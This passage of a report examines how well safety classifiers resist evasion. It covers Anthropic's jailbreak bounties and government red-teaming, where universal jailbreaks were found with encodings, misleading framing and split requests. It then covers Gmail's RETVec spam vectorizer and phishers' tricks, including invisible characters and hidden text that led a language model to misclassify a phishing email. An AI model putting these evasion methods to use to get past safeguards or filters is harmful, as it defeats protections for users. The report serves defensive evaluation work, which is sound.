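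The bounties also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made jailbreaks easier to find. But Anthropic also stopped counting queries against participants' credits. If people then sent more queries for each idea, the rate of jailbreaks per query would have fallen even if the classifiers were no stronger.

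The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed, compared with 23.7% in the original paper. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the uncertain figure based on 5,000 conversations. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

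Cunningham and colleagues also used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming as a fixed test, so they could compare many designs quickly. They still recommend regular human red-teaming, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

### Government testers and other experts

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore failed to predict what a different group of people would find.

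Government testers had even more help. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies the classifiers' exact scores, details of the design and unprotected versions of the models. The testers found several universal jailbreaks in successive versions, using encodings, misleading framing and split requests. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of blocking that attack. The company considers public bounties better for finding many varied attacks, and specialists better for finding subtle ones that require technical knowledge.

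The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested other companies' models. Computer Weekly reports that the institute found a way past every system it tested, but that its experts went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak over successive generations of models. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported what the institute believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which people had already broken.

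### Safeguards in use in 2026

Anthropic now applies safeguards to more subjects and adjusts them often, so test results go out of date quickly. It set the safeguards cautiously when it launched Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 passes flagged queries to an older model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false positives. An attack success rate measured in June might no longer be accurate after such a large change.

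Some published figures also measure much less than they seem to. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, which appears to be for cybersecurity, stops one jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. This figure measures how well Anthropic repaired a known weakness, not how well the classifier would do against a new technique.

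A classifier can also do well in every test and still not be running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Finding such a gap requires checking the whole system, including which traffic passes through the classifiers.

Monitoring real conversations provides evidence that none of these tests can. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it responds. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't reflect misuse that both missed. But since June 2026 the method has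 uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Some of it may have been deliberate evasion, though a classifier can also miss a harmful request that nobody tried to disguise.

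## Spam filters and the tricks found in real mail

Spammers were disguising their messages long before chatbots had safeguards, so email companies have many real evasion attempts to test against. Google has trained one part of Gmail's spam filter, the text vectorizer, on generated misspellings and published some results on real spam. The vectorizer turns words into numbers before the rest of the classifier processes them. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *RETVec*.

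### Similar numbers for a word and its misspellings

Many classifiers use a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. "Prize" might be a single entry, while "pr1ze" might break into "pr", "1" and "ze", which have no particular connection to prizes.

RETVec has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes the number that Unicode assigns to each character as 24 binary digits, so a word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. For example, the letter "i" is 105, or 1101001 without the leading zeros, and the digit "1" is 49, or 110001.

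Changing "prize" to "pr1ze" alters only three of the 384 digits. "Prrize" alters 16, because the extra letter moves the rest of the word along by one place. To cope with changes like this, a small neural network converts the 384 digits into 256 numbers that should be similar for a word and its misspellings. Bursztein and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. They took about 89 million distinct words in 157 languages and added about 9 million random strings of characters.
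2. Software made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with typos. A word could have up to four typos, in at most a quarter of its length.
3. The network trained on batches that contained two versions of the same word. It learned to place these close together and different words further apart.

The software used 22 kinds of typo.

| Type | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 11 | Repeated letters, punctuation, emoji, random characters from any script |
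| Substitution | 8 | Look-alike characters, neighbouring keys, changed capitals |
| Transposition | 2 | Two neighbouring letters swapped, three letters shuffled |
| Deletion | 1 | A missing letter |

Look-alike characters have their own rule. Invisible characters don't, so the network saw them only when the software happened to pick one at random.

During training, the network tries to reduce a penalty. Leaving out a rule that skips easy pairs, the penalty for one word is

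¼ ln(1 + e^(−4(s − 0.5))) + 1/40 ln(1 + Σ e^(40(u − 0.5))),

where s is the word's similarity to its other version, and the sum covers its similarity u to each different word in the batch. If a word and its misspelling have a similarity of 0.9, the first term is only 0.05, but at 0.3 it is 0.29. The second term works the other way round. One unrelated word adds almost nothing at a similarity of 0.3, but 0.30 at a similarity of 0.8.

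The training covers only spelling. It teaches the network to place "pr1ze" near "prize" but not to place "reward" there, so any protection against synonyms or paraphrases has to come from the rest of the classifier.

### Results on generated typos

Bursztein and colleagues built classifiers with several vectorizers and tested them on misspelled text. The next table shows their accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics, averaged over three types of classifier. SentencePiece is a common vocabulary-based vectorizer. The middle row uses RETVec's 384 digits without its trained network.

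| Vectorizer | No typos | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 50% | Typos in every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 91.8% | 89.9% | 82.8% | 51.5% |
| RETVec, digits only | 91.0% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 68.5% |
| RETVec, with trained network | 92.6% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 81.2% |

RETVec's lead over SentencePiece was less than two points when a fifth of the words had typos and 30 points when all of them did. These typos were much like those the network had trained on. In a second test with common human misspellings, RETVec was noticeably better once more than 30% of the words were misspelled, but people make those mistakes by accident.

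The researchers also attacked the classifiers with three search programs that edit characters, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The table gives the average success rate against two types of classifier, counting only stories that each had originally labelled correctly.

| Classifier | SentencePiece | RETVec, digits only | RETVec, with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of BERT | 71.3% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
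| Convolutional network | 71.0% | 51.1% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the vocabulary with character codes. Training on typos lowered the attacks' success rate by a further eight points for the convolutional network, but by less than one point for BERT. A developer who switched to RETVec and saw better results could easily mistake the effect of the encoding for the effect of training on generated typos.

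### Google's figures for Gmail

Google has published two sets of results, one in the RETVec paper and the other in *Improving text classification* (2023), a blog post from nine months later.

| | Paper, February 2023 | Blog post, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | Up about 0.51%, catching 38% of the spam the old model missed | "Detection rate" up 38% |
| False positives | Both models set to 0.80% | Down 19.4% |
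| Computing | Response time down 30% | Use of Google's AI chips down 83% |
| What changed | The vectorizer | The vectorizer and the size of the main model |

The blog post makes the gain sound much larger than it was. If an extra 0.51% of all spam was 38% of what the old model missed, the old model missed about 0.51 ÷ 0.38 = 1.3% of spam and the new one misses about 0.8%. A filter that catches nearly 99% of spam can't catch 38% more, so the blog post's figure presumably also refers to missed spam. Cutting misses by more than a third is still a substantial improvement for a service as large as Gmail.

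The paper's comparison is the more informative of the two because the researchers changed only the vectorizer and tested both models on the same internal collection of email. But the new vectorizer differed from the old one in both its encoding and its typo training, and the paper gives no Gmail result for the encoding alone.

Some of the gain may come from better handling of ordinary text rather than of disguised words. On product reviews in six languages, with no added typos, classifiers using SentencePiece misclassified 10.4% of reviews and those using RETVec 7.2%. That is 31% fewer errors, and the encoding alone accounts for a 25% reduction. If Gmail's old model had similar trouble with some languages, fixing that could explain much of the fall in missed spam. This is only a possibility, because the benefit was smaller on English text and sorting reviews is a different task from filtering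 spam.

Neither source breaks the results down by type of disguise, so it is unclear whether the newly caught messages contained altered characters. Testing the encoding without the trained network would isolate the effect of the typos. Neither source reports whether spammers changed their methods after the new filter went into use. The Gmail figures support RETVec as a whole. They are consistent with the idea that generated character edits help prepare a filter for real ones, but they don't establish it.

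### What senders of spam and phishing do

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money. Google says that people who try to evade its classifiers use look-alike characters, invisible characters and many added keywords. The first two are character edits, which people also use on social platforms to disguise abuse.

These tricks are old. The soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line, is invisible in most email programs. An article by SANS, a security training organization, traces its use in attacks to 2010 or earlier. *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* (Kopriva, 2025) describes a phishing email with soft hyphens throughout. Kopriva considers invisible characters quite common in the body of such emails but unusual in the subject line.

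Senders also hide whole words or paragraphs. An email is built like a small web page, so its code can contain text that the recipient never sees. *Too salty to handle*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes cases from March 2024 to July 2025. Some senders put hidden, irrelevant characters inside words that a filter might look for. Others added hidden sentences in another language, which can mislead software that identifies an email's language before other software checks it.

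In a demonstration, the Cisco researchers added a little hidden text to a real phishing email. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then classified the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. Software can prevent this by removing hidden text before the email reaches the classifier. Blocking every email with hidden content would cause false positives, because legitimate senders also hide content, such as alternative layouts for phones.

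Spammers can also put words and links in an image, where a text classifier can't read them unless other software extracts them first. QR codes are a common way to do this with links. Cybersecurity Dive reports that phishing attacks with QR codes rose from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March, and quotes Microsoft's researchers, who attribute the method to the limits of text-based scanning. But Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that the number had fallen to 8.3 million by June. From April to June, QR codes appeared in only about 0.5% of the 7.6 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected.

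Senders also quickly change how they deliver QR codes. PDF attachments carried 79% of them in April and 58% in June, while Word documents rose to 40%. Such changes can also have causes other than filters. In March, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that sells phishing tools, and by June the volume of phishing linked to it was 92% below its average for late 2025. A test set that matched the mix of real attacks in March would have been out of date by June, even if no classifier had changed.

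Some fraudsters don't need to disguise their text to get past a filter. In business email compromise, they pose as a colleague or business partner to obtain money or information. Microsoft found that 87% to 92% of the first messages were generic, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk. A filter can't block that question without blocking ordinary office email, and the fraudulent request comes only after a reply. Attackers also use channels other than email. By the end of June, malicious calls on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, were at nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

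#### Spam written by language models

*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda, estimates that language models wrote 51% of spam in April 2025. The researchers checked how often their detector mistook human writing for AI writing by running it on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those emails are a sensible baseline, but human writing may have changed since then, which could have changed the detector's error rate.

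*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, by Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), came out of this collaboration. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. This makes spam less like the text RETVec trained on, but a sender can still add invisible characters to a language model's clean prose.

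#### Which of these a text library can generate

| Practice | Attack family | Can a text library generate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | Character edits | Yes |
| Invisible characters | Character edits | Yes |
| Hidden words or paragraphs | None, because the visible text stays the same | It can write the extra text, but hiding it requires changing the email's code |
| Rewriting by a language model | Sentence rewriting | Yes, with a paraphrasing model |
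| Harmless first message, request later | Spreading a request over several messages | No, because it depends on the recipient's reply |
| Words or links in images | Outside the text | No, it needs software that makes images or documents |
| New attachment types, sending services or channels | Outside the text | No |

The tricks in the last two rows limit what any test of a text classifier can predict. A classifier could resist every edit in a library and still miss a phishing email that contains only a picture. The sender would have evaded the email filter as a whole, and a better text classifier would not help.

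### Why attackers choose cheap methods

The methods above take little effort compared with a search that needs hundreds of queries for one message. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers typically use such low-effort methods. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would change a model's score. Attack software can use gradients to find effective changes, but it normally needs access to the model's internal calculations or a similar model to work from.

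The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no evidence of real incidents that used gradients. They then examined a commercial phishing website detector. In July 2022 alone, it was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

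They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that rely on volume, such as sending many variants to see which gets through, and few messages reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The system combines several layers to reach a decision and doesn't act immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered the decision or why.

In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, entrants tried to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries oversimplifies the effort an attack takes, since a method that needs few queries can take a person a long time. Ziegler and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring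 time to failure.

Two of these three cases involve web pages, which differ from email text in many ways, but the economic argument applies to both. A spammer who can get through with invisible characters has no reason to pay for anything more elaborate. This gives developers a reason to block cheap methods first, though attackers may then switch to others. Elaborate methods have also become cheaper since 2022 because language models can write and revise attacks.

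### Successful attacks that nobody notices

Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from attacks that somebody noticed. If elaborate attacks are better at escaping notice, they will seem rarer than they are.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector that compares each web page with the websites of well-known brands. The detector treats a page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates one of them is high, and as harmless if its confidence is low. Only pages in between go to human analysts. A sample of these uncertain pages therefore leaves out every attack that fooled the detector completely.

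The distortion can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks use cheap tricks and 100 use an elaborate search. (The figures are invented.)

| Method | Attacks | Share noticed | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tricks | 900 | 90% | 810 | 90 |
| Elaborate search | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |

The defender sees 815 attacks, of which only 0.6% used a search. Searches account for 10% of all attacks and just over half of those that nobody noticed. Even an honest analyst with a large sample of the attacks the defender sees would conclude that real attackers hardly ever use searches.

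Some of a spam filter's failures become known because people receive the messages it misses and can report them. Kopriva found his example among messages delivered to an inbox, and Cisco Talos compared spam with legitimate mail using emails whose labels customers had corrected.

But recipients can report only the attacks they recognize, so the most convincing attacks, which are the most likely to cause harm, are among the least likely to be reported. Draganovic and colleagues showed phishing pages that had got past a real detector to 126 people who didn't know the study was about phishing. Most people spotted the crude pages, but some of the well-made ones deceived most participants, even IT experts.

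A report also contains the finished message but not the method used to write it. If a spammer used software to test hundreds of wordings on a private copy of a filter, the one that worked might look like ordinary rewriting. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for research into ways to infer an attacker's method from the attack.

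The same bias affects the other figures for email. Barracuda studied malicious emails that its own systems had detected, so if AI-written spam is better at evading those systems, its share of all spam is higher than 51%. Google's test could count an email as missed spam only if something other than the tested model had identified it as spam, so Gmail's true miss rates may be higher than 1.3% and 0.8%.

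An email provider could reduce the bias by having people label a random sample of delivered mail, much as Tonneau and colleagues did with tweets. The sample would have to be large. If one delivered email in 1,000 was spam that evaded the filter, labeling 10,000 emails would yield about ten examples, too few to estimate how often senders use each method. Reviewers would also have to read thousands of private emails, and would still miss any spam that deceived them.
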